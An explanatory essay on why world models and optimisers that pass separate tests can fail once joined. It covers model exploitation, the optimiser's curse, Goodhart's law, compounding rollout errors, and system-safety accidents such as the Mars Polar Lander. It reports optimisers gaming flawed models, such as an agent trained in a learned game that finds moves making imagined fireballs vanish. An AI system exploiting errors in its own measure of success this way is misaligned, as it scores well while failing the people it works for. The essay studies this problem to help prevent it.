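# Why testing a world model and an optimiser separately fails to predict how the combined system behaves

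## What a world model and an optimiser are, and how each is tested

A world model is a learned program that predicts the results of an action. An optimiser is a program that searches for the behaviour with the best predicted result. Engineers in robotics, driving and game playing often join the two, so that the optimiser can try out behaviour inside the world model thousands or millions of times before a machine acts in the real world. They also tend to test the two separately. Even when both score well, the combined system can behave badly, and researchers disagree about why and about how much improved testing would help.

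Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, trace the idea to control theory and to the cognitive science of the 1960s, which proposed internal models as a basis for mental simulation and planning. Two developments revived it. One was reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a numerical score) that used learned predictions in place of real trials. The other was large video generators, which learn a good deal about how things move from their training footage. Hou and colleagues require a world model to predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, in a form that helps with choosing among them, so generating plausible video is not enough. The predictions do not have to be pictures. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, also count models that predict object positions, compact numerical summaries of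 a scene, or only rewards.

### A robot arm and a drawer

When a robot arm opens a drawer, the state of the world at each moment includes the angles of the arm's joints, how far the drawer sticks out, and whether the gripper has hold of the handle. The arm takes an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres back, and the world changes to a new state. The true dynamics, written T, give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. T uses probabilities because the same pull may work once and slip the next time. A world model's learned dynamics, written T′, approximate T from recorded experience.

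A world model's representation of the state is already an approximation. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish the state of the world from the state a model represents, and note that the two generally differ. For example, a camera image of a drawer doesn't show how much friction the runners have.

A reward is a number that scores a step. For the drawer, the simplest choice is 1 at the step when the drawer opens and 0 at every other step. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Running a policy from a starting state produces a rollout, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. In a rollout inside a world model, each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so an error at step three carries into step four.

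The value of a policy, J, is the total reward expected along a rollout, with later rewards counting for less:

J_T(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over possible rollouts, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Opening the drawer ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 with γ = 0.99. The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

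Every policy therefore has two values, its return on the real drawer, J_T(π), and its return in the world model, J_T′(π). The engineer wants a high J_T, but the optimiser uses J_T′ to choose a policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls T and T′ exploitable when they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. More loosely, model exploitation is behaviour that, because the world model is wrong, scores well in it but does worse in reality.

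### Two ways of joining the parts

World models are attractive because real practice is slow and can damage equipment. In the experiments for *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot running a comparison policy broke the drawer so badly that two other policies were never tested on it.

One way to combine the two parts is to plan at the moment of acting. The system proposes candidate action sequences, simulates each in the world model, scores the outcomes, carries out the start of the best sequence, then takes a new observation and plans again. HWM, the planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, does this on a real Franka, a seven-jointed robot arm common in research laboratories, using world models trained on about 130 hours of recorded robot manipulation. An operator supplies a photograph of the goal, such as an open drawer. A neural network turns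 images into lists of numbers, and a plan scores well if the numbers predicted for its end state are close to those for the photograph.

HWM plans on two levels. In each of 15 rounds, a coarse search draws 3,000 candidate sequences from a probability distribution, keeps the best 22 and shifts the distribution towards them. The winning sequence provides an intermediate target. A fine search then tests 800 candidates in each of 5 rounds to find gripper movements that reach the target. HWM therefore simulates 49,000 sequences before the arm makes one small movement, and then the whole procedure repeats. Counts like this are one measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the optimiser selects for high-scoring options. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes the same kind of loop with a world model that takes candidate actions as sentences.

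The other way is to train a policy on rollouts from the world model. In *VLAW* (2026), the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the policy uses that prediction to pick its next action. This repeats until the rollout ends. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the actions in high-reward rollouts more likely.

In *DiWA*, Chandra, Nematollahi and colleagues (2025) applied this to opening a drawer. They trained a world model on six hours of "play", in which a person steers a simulated arm around a tabletop without a set task, and trained a starting policy to imitate 50 demonstrations. Then they froze the world model and improved the policy over 5 million steps inside it. Success at opening the drawer rose from 58% to 74% with no further practice in the simulator, and a real arm trained the same way also improved. They also had to learn the reward,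 so they trained a classifier on the demonstrations to estimate the probability that a predicted state counts as success. J_T′ can therefore be wrong because the world model mispredicts the movement or because the classifier misjudges it. In the more recent *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also use rollouts from a learned model, to train policies that take camera images and a written instruction.

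A planner searches again at every step, with a new observation to correct it. A trained policy's search happens during training, before the arm moves, so any errors from that search are already built into the policy. Some systems mix the two approaches. TD-MPC2, one of the robotics examples in *World Models* (2026), plans a short way ahead and combines that with learned estimates of value.

### Testing the parts, and what the tests hold fixed

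Engineers usually test a world model with a held-out test. They keep some recordings out of training, give the model the start of each one and the actions the robot took, and compare its predictions with what the cameras recorded. Zhou and colleagues trained on 2,000 recordings from 50 simulated tasks and scored the model on 50 others, using standard measures of image and video quality. The test for HWM compares lists of numbers instead of pictures, for predictions up to two seconds ahead. HWM's fine-grained model was more accurate within the first second, and its coarse model was more accurate beyond a second and a half.

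Both are open-loop tests, because nobody uses the predictions to choose an action. Wang and colleagues treat such a test as the minimum, enough to support a claim that a model's predictions are plausible. They also point out that image and video scores measure appearance, not whether the model gets cause and effect right.

To test an optimiser alone, engineers need predictions they can trust. The simplest source is a mathematical function whose best value is already known. A more realistic one is a hand-built physics simulator. For example, DPPO, the method Chandra and colleagues used for comparison, improves the same starting policy by practising directly in the simulator with the true success signal. It needed about 118,000 practice steps to match the 74% on the drawer.

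Zhou and colleagues kept the optimiser the same and changed the environment in which it trained the policy. On a bottle-handling task from 100 fixed starting positions, the policy began at 79% success. Training to convergence in the simulator itself raised this to 95%, training in their own world model raised it to 93%, and training in Ctrl-World, an earlier world model, left it at 79%.

In a held-out test, the actions all come from whoever or whatever made the recordings. If the operators always took hold of the drawer's handle, the test measures only predictions about doing that, and a model could score very well while predicting nonsense for a finger hooked over the drawer's top edge. In a simulator test, the predictions are correct by assumption, because whatever the simulator computes is what happens. Any odd way of opening the drawer that the search finds in the simulator therefore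 works there.

Joining the parts removes both conditions, because the optimiser now chooses the actions and uses T′ to choose them. According to Wang and colleagues, the controller goes to certain states because the model predicted that they would be useful, so confidence estimates that were reliable on recorded data can fail in those states.

Zhou and colleagues looked at the change of actions separately. They had their policy generate exploratory actions from held-out starting states, ran those actions in the simulator to get the true outcomes, and tested how well each world model predicted them. For their own model, a pixel-level measure of fidelity in the main camera view fell from 22.3 decibels on recorded actions to 18.6 on the policy's actions. This drop is only suggestive, because the two tests used different clips and a competing model, EVAC, scored slightly better on the policy's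 actions than on the recorded ones.

A closed-loop test lets the system act on its predictions and scores what happens in the real or a reference environment. *PiL-World* (2026) describes an intermediate test, which runs a frozen policy from the same camera image on the real robot and in the world model, then compares the two runs. The policy chooses the actions, but nobody has optimised it against the model. In HWM's closed-loop test, the system succeeded in 25 of 35 attempts at opening and closing drawers on the real arm. A single-level planner with the same kind of fine-grained world model and the same training data succeeded in 10.

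When a joined system fails such a test, the result alone doesn't show whether the predictions or the search was at fault. The one-level planner also failed all 50 of its attempts to pick up a cup and put it somewhere else. The HWM team then gave the planner a hand-made photograph of the halfway point, with the gripper at the cup, and let it work towards that first. With the same world model, it now succeeded 80% of the time, so the predictions were good enough for most of the job. The planner had failed because its score rewards getting closer to the final photograph, while picking up a cup means moving away from it for a while. This failure of the pair didn't require any error in the world model, so exploitation is only one of the ways in which a joined system can go wrong.

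Closed-loop tests also take a lot of resources, and less demanding tests are not reliable substitutes. Chandra and colleagues found that their real-world model made accurate long-range predictions on held-out recordings, but they still advise testing intermediate versions of the policy on the physical robot, because improvement inside the model does not always carry over to the robot.

Researchers draw four lessons from this. Some blame search, because an optimiser that compares enough options will find ones whose value the model overestimates. Safety engineers make the broader claim that safety is a property of the whole system, and that no collection of sound parts guarantees it. Others reply that the ordinary tests are too weak, and that testing a world model on the right states, actions and decisions can give enough warning. Many of the people who build these systems grant that the parts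 interact badly, but think that precautions in training and use can keep the combined system safe.

They disagree about whether a world model's scores on its own tests predict whether the combined system will succeed at its task, and about whether a stronger search turns small prediction errors into serious failures. They also disagree about how much anyone can establish by testing or analysing the whole system, since no test will cover every situation it later meets.

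## The view that search finds the model's errors

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a learned copy of its game. The game was a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 recorded games in which the agent moved at random. They then searched for a small policy, with about 1,100 parameters, that survived as long as possible in the world model.

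In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move to make it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber think such tricks were easier to find because the policy's inputs included the world model's internal memory.

Adding randomness to the world model reduced the problem. A setting called temperature controls how much the model's predictions vary from one rollout to the next. A policy trained at a temperature of 0.1 survived 2,086 steps on average in the world model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random (210). A policy trained at 1.15 survived 918 steps in the world model and 1,092 in the real game. At 1.3, the real score fell to 753 because the world model had become too hard to learn from.

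The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that search finds the model's errors than the result at temperature 0.1 is. The agent had to move in a particular way to make the fireballs vanish. At 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored well.

This kind of failure has a statistical explanation. A held-out test averages a model's error over recorded data. An optimiser selects the plans with the highest predicted scores, and overestimates are more common among those plans because an overestimate raises a plan's score.

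### The optimiser's curse

This happens even if the model has no general tendency to overrate plans, as Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed for business decisions. Suppose an optimiser compares several plans. Plan i has a true value μᵢ and a predicted value Vᵢ, and the predictions are unbiased, meaning that for any given plan the errors average out to zero. Let w be the winner, the plan with the highest prediction, and let b be the plan that is really best. Then

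V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand inequality holds because no plan is worth more than b, and the right-hand one holds because no prediction is higher than the winner's. The last term is the prediction error for one fixed plan, which averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors sometimes change which plan wins. This short version of the proof comes from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

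The size of the effect depends on how many plans there are and how much they differ. If three plans are all worth zero and the prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan's prediction averages 0.85. With ten plans it averages 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the plans' true values differ, because the best plan is then chosen more often. For three plans whose true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation.

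Errors that all the plans share do less damage. If a world model makes every drawer slide too easily, it overrates all the pulling plans, but their ranking stays the same. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good plans, each with an even chance of a prediction that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one prediction is too high 75% of the time, and the optimiser then picks an overrated plan. If the errors are identical, the chosen plan's prediction is right on average. Planners compare many near-copies of the same movement, so the 49,000 sequences HWM simulates before each movement give it far fewer than 49,000 independent chances to be wrong.

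Suppose a planner compares 256 plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The plans' true values and the world model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is the sum of a true value and an error, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 256 normal draws lies on average about 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan has an average predicted value of about 2.83 × 1.41 = 4.0. True values and errors contribute equally to the variation in predictions, so on average half of that 4.0 is error and the plan's true value is about 2.0.

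The chosen plan falls short of its prediction, but the search was still well worth doing, because a plan picked at random delivers 0 on average. Searching with a perfect model would have delivered 2.83. A bigger search widens the gap between the winner's predicted and true values, but it still finds a better plan. With 65,536 plans, the winner's predicted value is about 6.1 and its true value is about 3.0.

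Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each prediction with a prior expectation of what plans are usually worth. In the 256-plan case this means halving every prediction, so 4.0 becomes 2.0 and the disappointment disappears. However, the order of the predictions is unchanged, so the planner makes the same choice. The remedy can change the choice when the model is more reliable about some plans than others. Suppose the model predicts 3 for plan A, with an error spread of 0.5, and 4 for plan B, with an error spread of 2. The correction multiplies A's prediction by 0.8 and B's by 0.2, giving 2.4 and 0.8, so the planner now chooses A. Ben-Haim cautions that the remedy needs probability distributions, and it isn't clear where they would come from.

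### A rare error that does real harm

If we add a rare fault to the same set-up, the world model predicts +10 for one plan in 1,000 whose true value is −5. In that plan, the gripper might hook over the drawer's top edge, which opens the drawer in the model but pulls off the front panel in reality. The other 999 plans are unchanged.

A tester who checks 200 plans at random has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of missing every faulty one. The average size of the errors is also a poor guide, because it is about 0.80 without the faulty plans and 0.81 with them. Even a test that happened to include one faulty plan would give an average of only about 0.87. Squaring the errors before averaging shows a larger difference, about 2.1 instead of 1.0, but only if the test includes a faulty plan.

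But a search of 10,000 plans has a 99.995% chance of including at least one faulty plan. The best ordinary plan in a search that size has a predicted value of only about 5.4, so the search selects a faulty plan.

| Plans compared | Winner's predicted value, ordinary errors only | Winner's true value, ordinary errors only | Chance that a faulty plan wins, once they exist | Winner's average true value, once faulty plans exist |
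|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 23% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | −5.0 |

More search always helps when the model has only ordinary errors. With the rare fault, it helps up to about 50 plans, and beyond about 350 the planner does worse, on average, than if it picked a plan at random. The model and its test score are the same in every row.

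These are two of the four forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The case with ordinary errors is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high measure also selects for error. They argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. The faulty plans are an example of extremal Goodhart, in which an extreme value of the measure occurs in circumstances where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. This can happen because a model that is too simple fits well only within the range its makers observed, or because a different process takes over, as when wind speed follows one relation to height within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and another above it.

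*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, using Bayesian reasoning, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate. The worked examples fit this. Halving every prediction lowers the faulty plan's from +10 to +5, which is still higher than any ordinary plan's. To do better, the engineer would have to know that predictions near +10 usually mean a fault, and the test of 200 plans probably didn't include such a case.

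A lot therefore depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. Huge errors are much more common under a power law. If the errors follow one and have a thicker tail than the goal, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. A held-out test of ordinary size is a poor way to find out which kind of tail a world model's errors have, because it rarely samples very large errors.

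In the worked example, a prediction of +10 lies about seven spreads above the average, so an engineer could reject any plan with a score above 7. Real failures may not stand out like this. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied cases where planners using publicly released world models find a working plan and then drop it for one that fails. The failing plan had the better predicted score in all the problems where they could compare the two, 61 in a task called Wall (getting through a door between two rooms) and 21 in a task called Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm). Across problems, though, the score was nearly useless for telling failing plans from working ones, rating 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

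Some searches find few such plans, or none. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners on 50 maze problems. One followed gradients, repeatedly calculating which small change to the actions would most improve the predicted result. Its plans kept getting closer to the goal in the world model but not in the simulator. The other used the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many plans and shifts towards the best, much as HWM does. It showed practically no gap between model and simulator. Tian and colleagues also found that, in a maze, CEM never ended with a failing plan after finding a working one. On Wall, with a world model of the same design, it did so on 52% of the problems for which it had found a working plan. Sampling instead of following gradients may therefore help, but it doesn't prevent the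 problem in every task.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

So far each plan has had a single error, but a plan's predicted value comes from a rollout, and errors in a rollout can feed on each other. Suppose the world model adds an error of at most ε at each step, and suppose that one step can multiply an existing gap between the predicted and true states by at most L. After H steps the gap is at most

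ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate form of this growth rate. If the model adds an error of 1 millimetre per step and L = 1.2, the bound is 26 millimetres after 10 steps and 187 after 20. With L = 0.8, it never exceeds 5 millimetres, because each step shrinks the earlier errors. These are worst cases, but they show why one-step accuracy isn't enough to establish whether a model is good enough for planning. Contact is especially difficult, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), because a tiny difference in position can decide whether a gripper catches a handle or misses it. The same work lists several methods that reduce compounding error and concludes that none eliminates it.

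Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a small game to show how bad this can get. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side and is worth extra points when hit. The world model predicts each pixel from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the centre, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't predict where it will go next, although it can predict everything else perfectly.

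This flaw made the model with the lowest possible one-step error useless for planning, even though the agent can score by hitting targets anywhere. The model's first wrong bullseye produced an image unlike any in the real game, and so unlike any in its training data. Its prediction from that image was worse, and within a few steps whole targets were disappearing. Another model made the same errors when it started from real images but recovered from its own mistakes, so planning with it was possible. The two models would get the same score on a one-step test with recorded images.

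Errors compound over a rollout even when nobody is optimising anything. When there is an optimiser, compounding gives it larger overestimates to choose from. Shorter rollouts limit this compounding but can train worse policies. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts produced better robot policies throughout the range tested, possibly because more of them reached a success that the policy could learn from. The model was built to resist drift, so the result may not carry over to models that drift quickly.

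### Policies that move away from the data

Training a policy also changes which of the world model's predictions matter. The drawer policy starts out imitating human operators, and the world model was trained on many movements like theirs. As training changes the policy, its rollouts contain more movements that no operator made. Wu and colleagues point out that the imagined data follow the current policy, and a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. One system they describe, World-VLA-Loop, therefore keeps training the world model on the updated policy's rollouts.

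A policy can hardly get much better at a task without drifting from the behaviour in the recordings. A random player gave Ha and Schmidhuber enough data for a task of dodging fireballs, but they expected harder games to need repeated rounds of data collection, because an agent reaches some parts of a game only after it has learned to play. Zhou and colleagues add that training on a world model's false rollouts rewards a policy for exploiting systematic errors instead of making progress on the task. If the model overrates some unfamiliar movement, training pushes the policy to make that movement more often.

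Errors can also spread through value estimates. Many learning programs store an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step to a new state s′ with reward r, the program moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Dyna, a design from 1990, does this with imagined steps as well as real ones. If the world model predicts an s′ that can't exist, the program still uses the value stored for s′ to update its estimate for a real state. The agent can never visit s′, so no real experience corrects that value.

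Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these hallucinated values. They demonstrated the problem in Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. Their world model's only error was predicting that the agent could step into the border. They set every initial value estimate to 1, which made the border look valuable. With γ = 0.9, for instance, imagined steps would keep pulling the estimate for a square beside the border up towards 0.9, and the estimate for the next square inward towards 0.81. Three versions of Dyna that learned from the values of imagined states improved a little and then stalled, with the agent heading for the border instead of the goal. Two versions that learned only from the values of real states collected much more reward.

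Aminmansour and colleagues planted the error in Borderworld, so that experiment shows how hallucinated values spread but not how common they are. They also tested learned world models on three standard tasks. On Catcher and Puddleworld, all three versions that used imagined values did worse than the same learning method with no world model. On Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole, two of the three did better than the method with no model. On Puddleworld, one of the versions that used only real values also did worse than having no model, perhaps because it passed information back too slowly. Hallucinated values therefore explain some of the failures on these tasks, but probably not all.

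Letting the model keep learning while the agent acted did not reliably solve the problem. If a place's hallucinated value is too high, the agent may go there and collect data that correct the model, but if the value is too low, the agent stays away and the error can persist.

### The objection that this is ordinary distribution shift

A sceptic might reply that this is just ordinary distribution shift, in which a model loses accuracy on data unlike its training data. Engineers already address that by, for example, collecting more varied data or flagging unfamiliar inputs.

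The worked examples show that a shift isn't necessary. In both, the planner's candidates came from the same source as the tester's. The errors averaged zero across the 256 plans, but selection alone raised the chosen plan's average error to about 2.0.

An optimiser moves to new plans because they score highly, so the shift in the model's inputs is correlated with its errors. Moving the robot arm to a darker kitchen may also make the predictions worse, but there is no particular reason for those errors to favour the plans that score highest. Researchers who design proteins and other molecules have studied this problem, because they also search a model's predictions for the most promising candidates. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) defines feedback covariate shift as a change in the inputs that depends on the training data, while the true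 relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Beyond the training set* (2023) explains that in ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs come from a different but independent source. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for distribution shift, includes only data that do not depend on the model, so a good score on it is little evidence of how accurate a model will be under search.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs may not work either. Tian and colleagues applied a standard novelty score, which measures how far a plan's predicted end state lies from the training data. It was no better than chance at picking out failing plans, scoring 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. For all but one of the failing plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image. That makes sense, because the planner searched for plans whose predicted end state looked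 like the goal. Keeping every action within the range of the training data reduced the share of solved problems that CEM later lost from 52% to 37% on Wall, but left it at 16% on Cube.

The sceptic is still partly right, because a sequence of familiar actions can be unfamiliar as a whole. Tian and colleagues also traced the failures on Wall to training data in which the recorded positions disagreed with the images. Better data would help in such cases. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023), on protein design, argues more generally that these problems disappear to the extent that a model captures the true causes of what it predicts. It also points out that nobody knows which designs the search will propose until the model has been trained, so nobody can collect the right test data beforehand. Retraining on those designs changes the model, and the next search may then propose different ones.

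## The view that safety is a property of the whole system

Engineers who investigate accidents have long known that a system can be unsafe even when every part works as designed. Their explanation also applies without an optimiser that picks out errors, so it covers far more than robots with world models.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave an early version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. He argued that a system with two properties will have accidents now and then, however careful its operators are. One property is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "system accidents", and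 considered them "normal" in the sense that they result from the system's design.

Perrow's system accidents begin with several small failures that combine in an unexpected way. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extends the term to accidents that arise from interactions between components, even if no component fails. She adds that backup components, a standard protection against failure, can make such accidents more likely because they add interactions.

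### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues against the common assumption that accidents happen only when a component fails. She defines failure as a component not performing its intended function, as specified in its requirements. Reliability is the probability that the component meets those requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

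A system can therefore be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. A chemical plant may make its product very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. An old railway signal with a weighted arm stays safe even if its cable is unreliable, because the arm drops to "stop" if the cable breaks. Sometimes the two goals conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

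Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for an accident in which the parts worked as specified but their combination was unsafe. Suppose a world model meets its target on a held-out test and a planner reliably finds the best plan in a simulator, but the combined system pulls the front off a drawer. By her definitions, neither part has failed. Making the planner more reliable at finding the plan with the highest predicted score would not prevent the accident.

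### Safety as a control problem

Leveson wants engineers to identify constraints on how the whole system may behave and make sure that something enforces them, instead of trying to prevent failures. In a chemical reactor, for example, the temperature must stay below some limit. If the designers control it with a water-cooled condenser, water must also flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software operates the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. An engineer who studied only the catalyst valve would have no reason to write that rule.

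In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident is a failure to enforce such constraints. The model's basic unit is a loop in which sensors send feedback to a controller, which may be a person or a program. The controller uses the feedback to update its process model, an internal picture of whatever it controls. It then chooses a command based on this picture, an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the command, and the sensors measure what changed.

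A thermostat's process model may hold little more than the current and desired temperatures, while air traffic control needs a very complex model. Leveson says both must contain the current state, the required relationships among the system's variables, and the ways the process can change. If the model is wrong, the controller may give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. Leveson thinks that wrong process models can explain most component interaction accidents. The STPA method uses the same framework to look for hazards in a design.

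The control loops extend upwards to managers and regulators, who also act on beliefs about what they control. Leveson gives the example of a Titan rocket that lost its Milstar satellite because of a typing error in a flight data file. The developers were also wrong about their own testing. Each group thought another group was testing the software with the real file, when none of them was.

### Mars Polar Lander

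NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as the lander was about to descend to the surface. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, reconstructed the probable cause in its March 2000 report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*.

The lander was supposed to descend first on a parachute and then on its engines. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to shut off the engines within 50 milliseconds of the first leg touching down, or the lander could tip over.

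The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the movement could make the sensors give a brief false signal. In most ground tests, this signal lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always count as one. The software then stored "touchdown" for that leg and never cleared it.

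About a minute later, the radar would detect that the lander was 40 metres above the surface. The software would then check for broken sensors by looking for any that were already reporting contact. The false signal would have ended long before, so the sensors would pass. Because the software also had a touchdown on record, it would shut off the engines. The lander, falling at 13 metres per second, would speed up and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

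Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice under Mars-like temperatures, and both times the signals would have triggered an early shutdown. The cause is still only probable, because the original lander sent no data during its descent. In SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a board member said the evidence was compelling but could not rule out other causes.

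The project had several chances to find the problem. Engineers recorded the false signal in a leg test on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code without considering the signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. In June 1998, a test of the assembled spacecraft unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but someone had wired the sensors incorrectly. The team corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. The software also passed a test in which one sensor was stuck on, because its check for broken sensors worked as intended.

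An engineer found the fault by chance while testing the lander for 2001. He pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines still shut down. Adding one line of code to clear the stored value fixed the fault. A properly wired test of the whole spacecraft might well have exposed it in 1998, so this accident gives no reason to dismiss system tests. It shows that testing the legs and the software separately reveals little about how they behave together.

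### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 carrying 70 people landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. The official Polish accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, describes the rules that governed the aircraft's brakes.

Thrust reversers slow a plane by directing engine thrust forwards, which is dangerous in flight. The A320 therefore opened them only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each. The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed or wheel speed was above 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour) on both sides. The pilots could not override these rules.

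Earlier flights had reported sudden wind changes near the ground, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and leaned the plane to the right against a crosswind. The right main gear touched the runway at 15:33:48, 770 metres from its start. The nose wheel was down three seconds later, and a second after that the pilots pulled the reverser levers to full, but the reversers stayed shut. The left gear did not register contact until 15:33:57, when the plane had used 1,525 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers then rose fully within two seconds, the wheel brakes began to work after about four, and the reversers reached full power after five. The plane left the end of the runway at 72 knots at 15:34:19 and then hit an embankment, and two people died.

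Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated why the left gear took nine seconds. At 149 knots, about the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3, too little to compress both shock absorbers. The wheels slid on the water without spinning up, so the plane didn't meet the alternative condition for the spoilers either.

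According to the official report, the crew's decisions caused the accident, but the design of the braking system and gaps in the operating manual influenced those decisions. Leyman estimates that a rule requiring only one main gear and the nose gear, as on the later A330 and A340, would have stopped the plane after 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. But a slower approach or better grip would also have prevented the accident, and he doesn't think it useful to single out one cause.

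Leveson's *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* presents the Warsaw accident as a conflict between process models. The pilots believed the plane had landed, while the software's model showed it still in the air. Two safety constraints also conflicted, because reversers must never open in flight but must open promptly on the ground. A strict test for "landed" helps meet the first constraint but makes the second harder to meet. Leveson compares this with a 2012 landing in Moscow, where a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down too gently to trigger its switches. Assuming the reversers had opened, the pilots increased engine power to stop sooner, but the plane accelerated and ran into an embankment.

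### From a wrong sensor reading to a wrong world model

In both landings, the software's command would have been right if its model of the situation had been correct. A lander standing on Mars should turn off its engines, and a plane in the air should keep its reversers shut. Similarly, the plan with the highest return in the world model is the right choice for an optimiser if the world model is correct.

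| | Mars Polar Lander | Warsaw A320 | Robot arm with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Touchdown software | Braking software | Planner or trained policy |
| Process model | A stored touchdown value for each leg | "Landed" or "not landed", from the main gears | Predictions of what each movement will do |
| Error in it | "Touchdown" while still high above the ground | "Not landed" while rolling on two of three gears | Hooking the drawer's top edge opens it |
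| Command | Shut off the engines | Keep the reversers and spoilers closed | Hook the edge and pull |
| Result | A fall from 40 metres | Nine seconds without effective braking | A broken drawer |

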